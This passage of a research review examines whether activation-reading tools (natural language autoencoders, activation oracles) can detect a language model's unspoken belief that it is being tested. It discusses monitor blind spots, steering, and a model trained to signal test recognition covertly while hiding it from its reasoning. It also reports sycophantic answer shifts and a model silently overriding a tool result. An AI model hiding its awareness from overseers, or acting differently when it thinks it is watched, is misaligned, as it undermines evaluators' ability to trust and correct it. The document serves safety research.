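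The best layer differed from model to model. With Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was only 6% using activations from halfway through the network. At three-quarters depth, it was 41% according to the paper's main text and 35% according to its appendix. With Gemma-2-9B, the word was easiest to recover between about a quarter of the way and halfway through, and accuracy fell after that. An NLA that reads one fixed layer, as the Claude NLAs do, could miss information that is easy to recover at another depth. Torrielli and colleagues chose the layer for three of the oracles by testing on the same secret words, so their accuracy figures are probably a little high.

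Accuracy also varied widely between words. Qwen3-8B's oracle found "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12% of the time. Gemma-3-27B's oracle found "rock" 59% of the time, and Gemma-2-9B's oracle never found "song" or "wave". Each method's 6,000 answers cover only 20 words. Testing only two or three of them could have given almost any accuracy, and a test of evaluation awareness built from two or three scenarios would have the same weakness.

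Another limit of resampling for explanation-based judges is that it reveals random errors but not consistent ones, because all 20 outputs come from one verbalizer reading one set of activations. A verbalizer that describes every contrived story as a test will do so in nearly every output, so agreement will be high even when the description is wrong.

### Blind spots in retrained oracles

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that an oracle did worse in the Taboo game after training on activations from the model it would later inspect. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book"). Some versions gave helpful hints, while stricter ones refused to discuss the secret.

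They then trained an oracle on activations from each version, using the same training questions every time, and a base oracle on activations from the original Qwen3-8B. They asked all of these oracles for the secret words. For the hint-giving models trained only on Taboo conversations, the results were:

| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Exact word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
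| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle lost 23 points when it was trained on any secret-keeping model, and another 36 when that model had the same secret. A further test, in which the target model had two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", showed that the loss was specific to the word. The oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on the "moon" model did the reverse.

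The high scores in the first row may partly reflect clues in the text. Bersia and Gaintseva took activations from the target model's replies, and many of those replies were hints. If the model describes something green that grows on trees, a person could guess "leaf" from the text alone. The researchers included prompts where the reply gave no such clue, but the table averages over all the prompts. Clues in the text can't explain the drop from 94% to 35%, however, since all three oracles faced the same kinds of replies.

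The oracles that failed to produce the word still contained information about it. A linear probe on activations from late in these oracles identified the hidden word far more often than the one-in-five rate expected by chance. But when the researchers converted the same activations into next-word predictions, the hidden word often ranked low. They then undid the effects of training in one group of the oracle's layers at a time. Undoing them in layers 18 to 23, just past the middle of the network, did the most to restore the word. The information had evidently reached the oracle, and training had changed how the oracle used it.

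These experiments show where the failure occurs but not why training produces it. One plausible reason is that the oracle learned to ignore the secret because it was present in every training activation and never helped answer a training question. A similar problem could arise for evaluation awareness. If developers retrained a verbalizer on a model that always suspects it is being tested, that suspicion would be present throughout training, and the explanations might stop mentioning it.

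The evidence covers one base model and five words. The effect was also smaller with the stricter models, where every oracle did worse. The evidence also doesn't show that NLAs have the same blind spots, since they are rewarded for reconstruction, not for answering questions. In one NLA experiment that suggests otherwise, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started the verbalizer as a copy of a model with a hidden motive, and its explanations did mention that motive. Still, a developer who retrains a verbalizer should run the old and new versions on the same known cases before relying on the new one.

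### Facts in the input and the need for a text-only baseline

Most facts in ordinary conversations are in the text the target model reads, or follow from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs on facts of this kind in five known-answer evaluations. In each, they anticipated some information that an activation should contain and checked whether the explanation included it. They ran all five on the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at several stages of training.

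Scores rose during training on every evaluation, but some gains were small. On the Classification evaluation, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86%. The researchers suggest that the chosen activation may not contain the information needed, that the evaluation may be noisy, or that some of the information may be hard to put into words.

The starting score of 83% reflects only the warm start on Claude's summaries, so most of the final score could come from describing the text.

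Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably score highly on all five evaluations. They use the scores only to compare NLAs with each other, especially at different stages of training. The scores therefore can't show that an NLA reveals anything a reader of the transcript would miss.

Suppose a user writes, "My pupils always mix up ions and isotopes", and the explanation describes the user as a chemistry teacher. The description is right, and the target model may well have made the same inference. But the verbalizer could also have recovered the words "pupils" and "isotopes" from the activation and made the inference itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that explanations sometimes quote the input word for word. An NLA's explanations are under 500 tokens, so they can't reproduce a long conversation in full, but a few revealing words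 are enough to support a guess.

In their experiments with activation oracles, some oracles were first trained to reproduce the text just before an activation, and then to answer questions about activations. In an extreme case, the oracles with the most practice at reproducing text ignored the question on one evaluation and tried to write out the preceding text.

A text-only baseline shows how much of a score can be achieved without activations. A text judge reads the same transcript, up to the same token, and answers the same question. If it scores 95% and the explanation-based judge scores 86%, the explanations preserve much of the transcript's information, but the result gives no reason to use them instead of the transcript. An explanation-based judge can show an advantage only on cases where the text judge does poorly, as with the Taboo words.

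Questions to an oracle need a second baseline because the question itself can suggest the answer. To measure this baseline, the researcher asks the question with no activation or with one from an unrelated text. In the Taboo game, it is 5% by design. For "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?", the baseline must include cases where the model is unaware, because a verbalizer that always answered yes would be right in every case where the model is aware.

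Simple methods can also match an oracle. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to describe the film *Her* and found three errors among the 14 details it gave. Their oracle marked three details as doubtful, and two of those were errors. Asking Qwen3-8B follow-up questions about its own statements worked about as well. This was a single example, but because of it the researchers decided not to pursue detecting false statements as a main test.

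Testing an explanation-based judge on facts stated in the input can still reveal its failures. If it often misses something stated plainly in the prompt, we have little reason to trust it when it reports no sign of an unstated suspicion.

### Which claims are true

Researchers can also check the rest of an explanation against the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts, including one about Korean historical records. Claude Haiku 4.5 then split each explanation into claims and judged whether the text supported each one. Haiku sometimes misclassified claims, so the results are approximate.

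General claims were true more often than specific ones. For instance, the explanations of the Korean text correctly described its subject as the records of the Joseon dynasty, but wrongly claimed that it mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle of that dynasty. Most false claims were also wrong in detail but related to the subject. False claims were common overall, and the researchers advise scepticism about any individual factual statement.

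Claims that recurred across explanations were more likely to be true. The researchers took the claims in the explanation of a text's last token and counted how many of the explanations for nearby earlier tokens also contained them. A recurring claim may still be false, because neighbouring tokens often have similar activations and the verbalizer may make the same mistake about several of them.

Reconstruction is a weaker check. Deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting a false claim did more damage if the claim was related to the text. Both patterns are too noisy to be used to tell whether a particular claim is true.

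Activation oracles confabulate too, and their mistakes can be harder to recognize because the question contains a cue. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle why the assistant had answered as it did. The oracle invented an explanation about the name "C4YOURSELF" being easy to remember.

The rule that flags a transcript if any one of 50 explanations is positive can flag it because of a claim that appears only once, and such claims were less often true in the Korean example and others like it. The 50 tokens are also scattered at random through the response, so the judge usually can't check whether neighbouring tokens produce the same claim. For each positive explanation, a researcher could run the verbalizer on the surrounding tokens and see whether the claim recurs. Requiring recurrence would probably reduce false alarms, but it could miss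 a suspicion that the model represents only briefly.

None of these checks measures whether claims about the model's thinking are true. A verbalizer could describe the text accurately but describe the model's thinking poorly. The advice to trust general themes is particularly risky here, because "this resembles a safety test" may accurately describe the prompt even if the model has not drawn that conclusion.

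Researchers can sometimes test a claim about a model's reasoning by another method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Opus 4.6 use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but they rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then used that answer. To check this, the researchers traced which internal features influenced the final answer. A feature for "ends in 91" was active before the tool call, and the model drew on its earlier answer more strongly than on the tool's result.

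The same explanations referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and not planned to deceive anyone. A grader that only looked for such references would have flagged the transcript.

### Did the hint change the answer?

The rigged-tool example is a single case. Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, a self-published study, tested a claim about reasoning on many cases with known outcomes. Sood asked language models the same question twice, once neutrally and once with some pressure towards a particular answer. The pressure took four forms:

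- a user with a short biography who states an opinion, in questions from a collection of tests for sycophancy
- the same kind of user, in questions from an international opinion survey
- a claim that most people had chosen a certain option
- four earlier questions that all had the same letter as their answer

An answer counted as swayed if it changed from the neutral answer to the option the pressure favoured. All the questions asked for opinions, since a model might change its answer to a factual question just to correct a mistake. The models always gave their most likely output, so random variation couldn't change an answer.

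The study used two publicly released NLAs, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model. Each explained the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began to answer. Sood first tried a language model as the grader but dropped it after it failed to detect a planted word. Sood then trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the explanations and tested it only on questions left out of training.

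On the survey questions, the explanations were very informative about the answer. The classifier could tell which option the model was about to choose with an AUC of at least 0.98. It could also tell which option the pressure favoured, with an AUC of 0.81 or 0.92 in the two cases where Sood could measure it. But its AUC for whether the pressure had changed the answer was only about 0.6. Two comparisons help to interpret that figure:

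| Used to predict whether the answer was swayed | AUC, user's stated opinion | AUC, majority opinion |
|---|---|---|
| NLA explanation | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| The model's answer alone | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Linear probe on the same activation | 0.68 | 0.86 |

The answer alone predicts a little because a swayed answer always matches the option that the pressure favoured. The explanations did no better than the answer alone. The probe did better, and much better for majority opinion, so the activation contained relevant information that the classifier couldn't get from the explanation. Sood points out that this comparison of probes and NLAs isn't fair, because the probe was trained on exactly this question and the NLA was not.

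The classifier did better on the sycophancy questions, predicting swayed answers from the explanations with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.92. Sood attributes this to an easier dataset, with only 32 distinct claims in many versions and 47% of answers swayed, compared with 6–23% for the survey questions. That may be right, but the failure still isn't universal. The classifier also only counts words, so a careful reader might find a connection that word counts don't capture.

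Sood suggests that NLAs leave this information out because reporting it doesn't help rebuild the activation. To test this, Sood added a sentence to 200 explanations for each NLA, stating either that the user's opinion had influenced the model or that the model had reached its own conclusion. True sentences helped reconstruction no more than false ones, and both were worse for reconstruction than a sentence on an unrelated subject.

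This fits the suggestion but only weakly supports it. The 200 explanations came from the sycophancy questions, where the original explanations already predicted swayed answers well. The added sentences were also unlike anything in the reconstructor's training data, so it may not have been able to use them even if the information was valuable. Sood also claims that no prompt or verbalizer could recover the missing information under this training objective, which goes beyond what the experiment tested.

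Evaluation awareness, too, can be present without affecting what a model does. An explanation may mention signs of a test, and the model may then refuse to do something harmful. Even if both observations are correct, the model might also have refused in real use. To find out, researchers have to change the signs of a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

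## Tests that change the model's situation

Researchers can also test a judge even when nobody can label what the model believes. They change cues that should strengthen or weaken the model's belief that it is being tested, and predict whether the judge's reading will rise or fall. If the reading moves as predicted under several different changes, that is some evidence that it tracks the belief.

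The design assumes that the change moves the model's belief in the predicted direction and affects the judge's reading only through that belief. If the model still recognizes a test as a test after it is rewritten to seem realistic, a good judge will look insensitive. If the rewrite also removes the test's multiple-choice layout, a judge that only recognizes layouts will look good.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied this design to Claude Opus 4.6. They compared evaluations with real use, added vectors to the model's activations, and rewrote evaluations to look more like real use. Their NLA-based judge flagged a transcript if any of 50 explanations referred to a test. A separate grader recorded whether Opus 4.6 had mentioned a test in its own text, since a verbalizer could just repeat what the model had already written.

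### Evaluations compared with ordinary traffic

The comparison covered seven alignment evaluations, which look for harmful behaviour such as blackmail, and nine capability evaluations, which measure skills such as programming. The controls came from real use: internal transcripts from Claude Code (Anthropic's programming assistant), random conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data, and conversations flagged for harmful content or jailbreak attempts. The flagged conversations are the hardest control because they can resemble alignment evaluations.

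The judge flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test in its written text. It mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail evaluation, where, surprisingly, the NLA rate was lower than the verbalized rate. Anthropic's announcement gives NLA rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% on ordinary Claude.ai conversations.

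Readings were low on all the controls, including the conversations flagged for harmful content, so harmful content alone doesn't usually trigger the judge. The judge flagged 2 of the 50 Claude Code transcripts, and both were about designing evaluations.

### How well the controls support a 5% cut-off

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the 4% from Claude Code as an approximate noise floor, which is why they count evaluations above 5%. But 50 transcripts give only a rough estimate of a rare event. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, is

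(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p̂ = 0.04, n = 50 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs from 1.1% to 13.5%.

How strongly the count of ten evaluations suggests that Opus 4.6 suspected something depends heavily on where the judge's false-alarm rate falls in that range. Suppose each evaluation had 50 transcripts and the judge raised false alarms on 4% of them. An evaluation exceeds 5% if it has three or more flags, which would happen by chance about a third of the time. We would therefore expect about five of the 16 evaluations to exceed 5% by chance, and ten or more would do so only about 1% of the time. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, about 14 of the 16 would exceed 5% even if Opus 4.6 never suspected anything.

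The larger individual readings are better evidence than the count. On the same assumption of 50 transcripts, 26% on SWE-bench Verified would be 13 flags. By Fisher's exact test, a difference as large as 13 flags versus 2 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The 16% on destructive coding would be 8 flags, and a difference as large as 8 versus 2 would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so that result is only suggestive on its own.

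The true floor is probably nearer the bottom of the interval. The reading on ordinary Claude.ai conversations was under 1%, and excluding the two conversations about designing evaluations, the judge raised no false alarms in 48 transcripts, which puts the upper limit at about 6%. Excluding those two is generous to the judge, though, because they may not be isolated cases. A model that helps someone design an evaluation has to represent the idea of an evaluation, and the judge apparently mistook this for a suspicion of being tested. It could make the same mistake in any test scenario that mentions audits or monitoring.

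Anthropic later used a larger control for Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model. According to the model's system card (the document describing its pre-release testing), the verbalizer read only the colon after "Assistant" at the start of each turn. Of about 2,700 turns in 465 Claude Code transcripts, seven showed signs of awareness. Those turns came from at most seven transcripts (1.5%), with an upper confidence limit of about 3%.

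In automated behavioural audits of the same model, where another model plays out risky scenarios with it, 7.6% of turns showed awareness and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Before counting, Anthropic removed scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring, which makes copying from the prompt less likely. The low rate in Claude Code doesn't directly apply to the Opus 4.6 experiment, because that experiment used a different model and chose tokens differently. Anthropic also warns that false readings could be more common in high-stakes real use, which most coding sessions don't resemble.

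### Steering towards and away from awareness

Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs. The vectors for Opus 4.6 came from its pre-release audit, which Anthropic describes in that model's system card. The researchers gave the model pairs of prompts, one indicating an evaluation and one not, and subtracted the activations. One pair described the assistant as "an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and as "an AI having a conversation with a user". At each layer ℓ,

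v_ℓ = h_ℓ(test prompt) − h_ℓ(control prompt)

h′_ℓ = h_ℓ + α · c · v_ℓ

The constant c is the same at every layer. It sets the scale so that a strength α of 1 corresponds to the average size of an activation in the middle layer. A positive α steers the model towards awareness, and a negative α away from it. Anthropic used a strength of 0.1, roughly the most it could apply before the model began producing strange outputs.

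Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 at +0.1 and −0.1 on six evaluations, and on all six the NLA reading rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering. The six included GPQA Diamond and MMLU, two sets of exam-style questions on which Opus 4.6 never wrote that it suspected a test. They also re-analysed audit transcripts from nine alignment evaluations, with steering from 0 to −0.1. Six of the nine had almost no measured awareness without steering, so steering couldn't lower it much. On the other three, both the NLA reading and the verbalized rate fell steadily as the steering grew stronger.

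### Why steering may not change a belief

Anthropic added the vectors at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads. The activation it read therefore already contained a "testing" vector, which the verbalizer could have described whether or not the vector had changed what the model believed.

Verbalizers can name injected concepts. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* injected vectors for 58 concepts into Qwen3-8B at layer 12 and checked whether the explanations named the concept. An NLA trained on layer 24 named it more reliably when given an activation from layer 12 or 18 than one from layer 24. An injected concept is apparently easiest to read close to the layer where it was injected, and in the Claude experiment it was read at that same layer.

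A vector made by subtraction can also carry incidental features of the prompts used to make it. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about social norms with answers labelled A, B and C (*What Does Activation Steering Control?*). When they reassigned the letters and applied the same vectors, the model's answers shifted toward the old letter more than toward the judgment it had originally stood for. Similarly, a vector made from sentences about "testing" may carry the word or the subject more strongly than the model's belief that it is being tested.

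There is some evidence that the Opus 4.6 vectors changed the model's behaviour as well as its explanations. When Anthropic steered against the vector from the two prompts quoted above, Opus 4.6 cooperated more often with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and it mentioned tests less often. Random vectors, made from pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station", had much smaller effects. But blackmail and two similar misbehaviours stayed near zero under all the steering conditions, even where mentions of a test fell sharply.

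Anthropic offers two possible explanations for the increase in misuse. Opus 4.6 may behave worse when it believes a situation is real, or considering whether a situation is a test may be part of how it recognizes misuse, in which case steering damaged that ability. The second explanation could hold even if steering didn't change what the model believed about the particular situation.

Steering also changes what open models write. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that steering along probe directions raised a grader's average score for verbalized awareness by about 0.7 in Olmo3-7B Think, but only by about 0.2 in the larger Olmo3-32B Think. At some steering strengths and layers, Qwen3-32B returned empty responses. If a model starts writing about tests after researchers add a "testing" vector, the vector may have changed the model's assessment of its situation, or it may only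 have made the topic more likely to appear in the output.

If steering vectors and NLA readings measure the same state, they should also agree without steering. Anthropic checked something close to this with Claude Mythos Preview, using a probe built from the difference between prompts with phrases such as "this is a test" and prompts without test framing. The probe was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer-based readings. The verbalizer's response to an injected vector may therefore be weak evidence of what produces its ordinary readings.

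A stricter experiment would add the vector only while the model reads the prompt, then take explanations from later, unsteered tokens. The verbalizer would not receive the vector directly, although later tokens could still carry traces of it. Researchers could also inject a vector for a related subject, such as school exams. If the judge's reading rose just as much, the judge would be responding to the topic.

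Another steering experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues comes closer to changing a belief. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers took the NLA's explanation of one token in the system prompt and changed "reward" to "penalty". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference at that token. Odd answers increased more than with a random vector. The edit didn't mention any particular number, so the vector couldn't work just by making the model more likely to say a word from the explanation.

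Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal link between the state and the choice. But they argue that the state might still be a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards a certain output, either of which would respond the same way. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it through Anthropic's public interface. Still, an equivalent experiment for evaluation awareness would be useful. It would change "safety evaluation" to "real request" in an explanation, steer the model with the difference, and test whether the model acts differently.

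### Making the tests more realistic

For the third manipulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. One GPQA question gave measurements from an unknown chemical compound and four lettered options. In the rewritten version, a user says they have just made the compound in a lab, lists the same measurements and four possibilities in ordinary sentences, and thanks the assistant. The researchers checked a sample by hand to make sure the tasks had stayed the same, and a separate Claude grader often judged the new versions more realistic.

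The NLA reading was equal or lower on the rewritten prompts in all eleven evaluations, but several of the differences could be due to chance. In some evaluations, the reading started close to zero and had little room to fall, so an unchanged reading there is almost uninformative.

The researchers left the system prompts unchanged because many contained tool descriptions that the tasks needed, which may have limited the effect. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that, in open models given scenarios that tempt them to misbehave, awareness depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt eliminated the awareness. If Opus 4.6 behaves similarly, a rewrite could add convincing detail to a user's message but leave the main reason for suspicion in place. A small fall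 in the reading could then mean either that the judge is insensitive or that the model's belief hardly changed.

### Belief or benchmark format?

Šekrst and Geld's objection is that the judge might respond to artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting. The three manipulations don't bear on this equally:

| Change | Prediction if the judge tracks belief | Prediction if it tracks format | Result |
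|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations instead of real use | Higher | Higher | Higher on many evaluations |
| More realistic prompts | Lower | Lower | Equal or lower |
| Steering with the prompt unchanged | Moves with the steering | No change, unless the vector carries format | Moves with the steering |

Neither the comparison with real use nor the realism edits can separate the two explanations. Benchmarks and user messages differ in both respects. The chemistry rewrite made the situation more believable, but it also removed the letters in front of the options and added a greeting. Devbunova's probe relied almost entirely on layout features like these.

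Steering is the most relevant manipulation because it can change the reading without changing the prompt's format. But it doesn't show what produced the original readings. The steering vectors also come from prompts about testing, so they could easily contain whatever the model associates with tests, including their usual format.

Multiple-choice layout can't be the whole explanation, however. Both of Devbunova's probes classified every prompt in AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests, as deployment. A judge that depended on layout alone should also miss safety tests that have no benchmark layout, yet the NLA judge flagged 16% of the destructive-coding transcripts. Something about the content must have triggered those flags, perhaps the model's suspicion or just the contrived situation.

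For capability benchmarks, the judge's definition of awareness partly includes recognizing the format. The grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions" as signs of awareness. A model could recognize such conventions without thinking it was being tested. The 26% on SWE-bench Verified may therefore be a fair measure of how often Opus 4.6 recognized the type of task, but a less reliable measure of how often it thought it was being evaluated.

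Reconstruction doesn't help choose between these descriptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a surrogate scorer, based on reconstruction error, on matching each explanation to the right activation out of 40. It succeeded 95.0% of the time, and 94.9% after the experimenters made one claim in each explanation false. The false claim increased the reconstruction error (measured as an angle between activations) by 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees for an explanation of a different activation. Changing "looks like an evaluation" to "believes this is an evaluation" is a similarly small edit, so the loss probably does little to train the verbalizer to choose the correct one.

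A better test would separate a prompt's format from the model's belief that it is being tested. The most informative prompts would have an exam layout but clearly come from real use, such as a parent uploading a child's marked worksheet and asking why the third answer was wrong. The test could also include the opposite case, in which an agent works on an ordinary-looking task and gradually finds that none of its actions have any effect. If the reading was low for the worksheet and rose as the agent's evidence accumulated, format would be a much less plausible explanation. Rewriting real requests as benchmark items wouldn't separate the two, because a benchmark layout is also a good reason to suspect a test, and a higher reading would fit both explanations.

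### Direction without calibration

Even if the judge does track belief, the manipulations show only the direction of the relationship. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that a reading of 20% doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 believes it is in an evaluation 20% of the time, and they recommend using the readings only for comparisons.

A judge could pass all three tests even if its percentages were badly wrong. Suppose the model suspects it is being tested in 20% of transcripts before a realism edit and 10% afterwards. One judge might report 60% and 40%, and another 4% and 2%. Both would correctly report a drop, but their rates would be far from the true ones.

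Results on the blackmail evaluation suggest that this is a practical problem. During the Opus 4.6 audit, Anthropic applied the same 50-token rule with an activation oracle in place of the NLA. The oracle-based judge found very high rates of unverbalized awareness, whereas the NLA-based judge gave a lower rate than Opus 4.6's own written remarks. Steering away from awareness considerably reduced the oracle-based rate but left it fairly high, even though the written remarks almost disappeared. Opus 4.6 may still have suspected a test but stopped writing about it, or the oracle may have been describing a contrived story, which steering hadn't changed.

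Comparisons are safest within one evaluation, such as the same tasks before and after a realism edit. Comparing different evaluations requires the judge to be equally sensitive on all of them. Differences in response length alone can make its sensitivity vary, because 50 tokens cover most of a short answer but very little of a long one. Even within one evaluation, an edit that makes the model's answers much shorter could change the judge's reading without changing the model's beliefs.

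### Asking the model instead

Asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation takes much less work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the answers might reflect its belief too, but give two reasons for preferring NLAs.

One reason is that a follow-up question lets the model reread the whole transcript and combine clues it hadn't put together while working. The verbalizer receives only one activation, so the researchers speculate that it is less able to draw new conclusions.

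However, the researchers acknowledge that the verbalizer could infer more than the activation contains. With 50 activations per transcript, it has many chances to infer from a story's details that the story is a test.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Qwen3-8B identified a writer's native language, a blogger's age group and a book's historical period more accurately from NLA explanations of a few activations than from the text itself, for almost every wording of the question. The explanations therefore brought out information that Qwen3-8B didn't use well when asked directly. This advantage may be smaller for stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone than Qwen3-8B did. The result also doesn't show that Qwen3-8B had inferred anything about the writer while reading, because the verbalizer could have made the inference instead. The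 timing argument depends on the verbalizer not making such inferences.

The other reason is that a deceptive model could lie to its testers when they ask a follow-up question. The verbalizer's training rewards it for describing the activation fully, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it may report honestly even when the target model would not.

This is an advantage if it holds, because a follow-up question is least reliable for the models that testers worry about most. But training rewards the verbalizer for reconstruction, and a false claim can barely reduce that reward. The verbalizer also starts as a copy of the target model, so it may inherit a tendency to avoid certain subjects. The NLA that started from a model with a hidden motive did mention that motive, but this is evidence from only one model. If a verbalizer left out a suspicion of being tested, steering and realism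 edits might not reveal the omission, because the reading would stay near zero throughout, just as it would if the model had never suspected anything.

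## Tests on models trained to have a hidden state or goal

When a judge reports no suspicion of a test, it may have missed one, or the model may not have had one. Researchers can tell which by training the model to record its suspicion somewhere the judge doesn't read. Donnelly and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognizes a test, and to avoid discussing tests in its written reasoning. This marker gives each prompt its own label. The secret-word models described earlier have the same right answer in every conversation, so they can't be used to test whether a judge follows a state that comes and goes.

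### Training a model to mark tests

The first phase used synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a model learns an invented fact from many documents that treat it as true. The invented fact was that a company called Guild AI makes the X100 series of models, which print § once in each answer they give during an evaluation. GPT-4.1 wrote about 164,000 of these documents, in formats such as blog posts and academic papers. The researchers could then make the behaviour more reliable by stating in the system prompt that the model belongs to the X100 series.

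Nobody labelled individual prompts as tests in this phase, so the model had to rely on its own concept of an evaluation. The background story for the documents helped somewhat by mentioning typical signs of an evaluation, such as grading language and benchmark-style instructions.

The model learned to print the marker, but it also reasoned at length about whether it should. § appeared in the reasoning of 56% of transcripts from a sample of eight datasets. The second phase removed this reasoning. The researchers collected transcripts from ten benchmarks and from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. They kept only the benchmark transcripts with a marker and the WildChat transcripts without one. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, then deleted any mention of evaluations or the marker from the reasoning.

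The researchers first trained Qwen to imitate 5,000 of these edited transcripts. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one, with the edited transcripts as the preferred responses and the originals as the rejected ones. They also added a second copy of every pair in which the rejected answer got the marker wrong, either by omitting it from a benchmark answer or by adding it to a WildChat answer.

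The second copies reward the marker on benchmark prompts and penalize it on users' prompts. Because of the earlier filtering, this matched what the model had already done on those prompts, but it could still have taught the model to link the marker to a prompt's source or style. The marker began as a sign of the model's own judgment, but it may now partly indicate the setting.

The training hid the state from readers of the transcript. Among the transcripts a grader checked, at least 86% of those with a marker in the answer did not mention a test in the reasoning.

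### What the marker responds to

The marker appears much more often on exam-style questions than on safety tests. The table compares the marker's rate in the trained model with what the original Qwen3.5-27B wrote in its reasoning. The trained model had the X100 system prompt, either alone or with one added sentence.

| Dataset | Original model calls the question test-like | Original model suspects the user is testing it | Marker | Marker when told it is being evaluated | Marker when told it is not |
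|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 34.5% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 44.5% | 1.5% | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.5% | 14.0% | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with hints of a test) | 10.0% | 14.5% | 11.7% | 70.8% | 0.3% |
| Triggers (harmful tasks with hints of a test) | 8.0% | 27.0% | 4.8% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
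| Agentic Misalignment (blackmail and similar scenarios) | 4.5% | 13.5% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real users) | 7.5% | 9.5% | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

Adding "You are currently undergoing capability evaluation" to the system prompt raised the marker rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 94.3%. Adding "You are not currently being evaluated" brought it below 1% on every dataset. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that the marker depends on the model's evaluation status, not just on question formats.

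These shifts connect the marker to the idea of evaluation, but they are weaker evidence about what the model believes. An MMLU question looks just as much like a benchmark item after the model reads that nobody is evaluating it. A model weighing the evidence might still suspect an evaluation at least occasionally, yet the marker almost disappeared. The model may simply have treated the sentence as an instruction about the marker. Some of the training transcripts also contained the sentence about undergoing evaluation, so the model could have learned a direct response to it. A sentence describing the model as deployed for an enterprise customer left the MMLU rate almost unchanged at 98.3%. The researchers point out that a deployed model can still be under evaluation, but the result also fits a marker that responds mainly to the word "evaluated".

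In Agentic Misalignment's agent scenarios, by contrast, the marker appeared in only 0.4% of transcripts even when the system prompt announced an evaluation. The researchers attribute this to the difference between these tasks and the training prompts. A judge that correctly detected awareness in these scenarios would score badly against the marker, although these are among the tests where developers most want to detect awareness.

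To compare the marker with the original model's remarks prompt by prompt, the researchers used Kendall's τ_b, a measure of association that runs from −1 to 1. For two yes/no variables it reduces to

τ_b = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

where *a* counts the prompts on which both are positive, *d* those on which both are negative, and *b* and *c* the two kinds of disagreement. Over 3,176 prompts, the marker's association with remarks that a question was test-like was 0.42. Its association with remarks that the user was testing the model was −0.09. The marker appeared on 72.4% of the prompts that the original model had called test-like and on 16.5% of the others.

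So the marker mostly reflects recognition of exam-like questions and misses most suspicions about the user's purpose. Even the 0.42 may come largely from differences between datasets. On MMLU, for example, the marker appears on nearly every prompt, whether or not the original model remarked on it.

### Predicting the marker from activations

The researchers used the marker to test ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian Lens's output, and an activation oracle with 18 combinations of question and layer. They built all of these on the original model, so none could have learned what § meant. They took activations at 11 positions, from the first token of the user's message to shortly after the answer begins, all before the marker.

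The best results generally came from the last token before the model starts reasoning. The table gives the AUC at that token for the best version of each method. The last column is the median without BBH.

| Method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median | Median without BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 | 0.527 |
| Jacobian Lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 | 0.657 |
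| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 | 0.562 |

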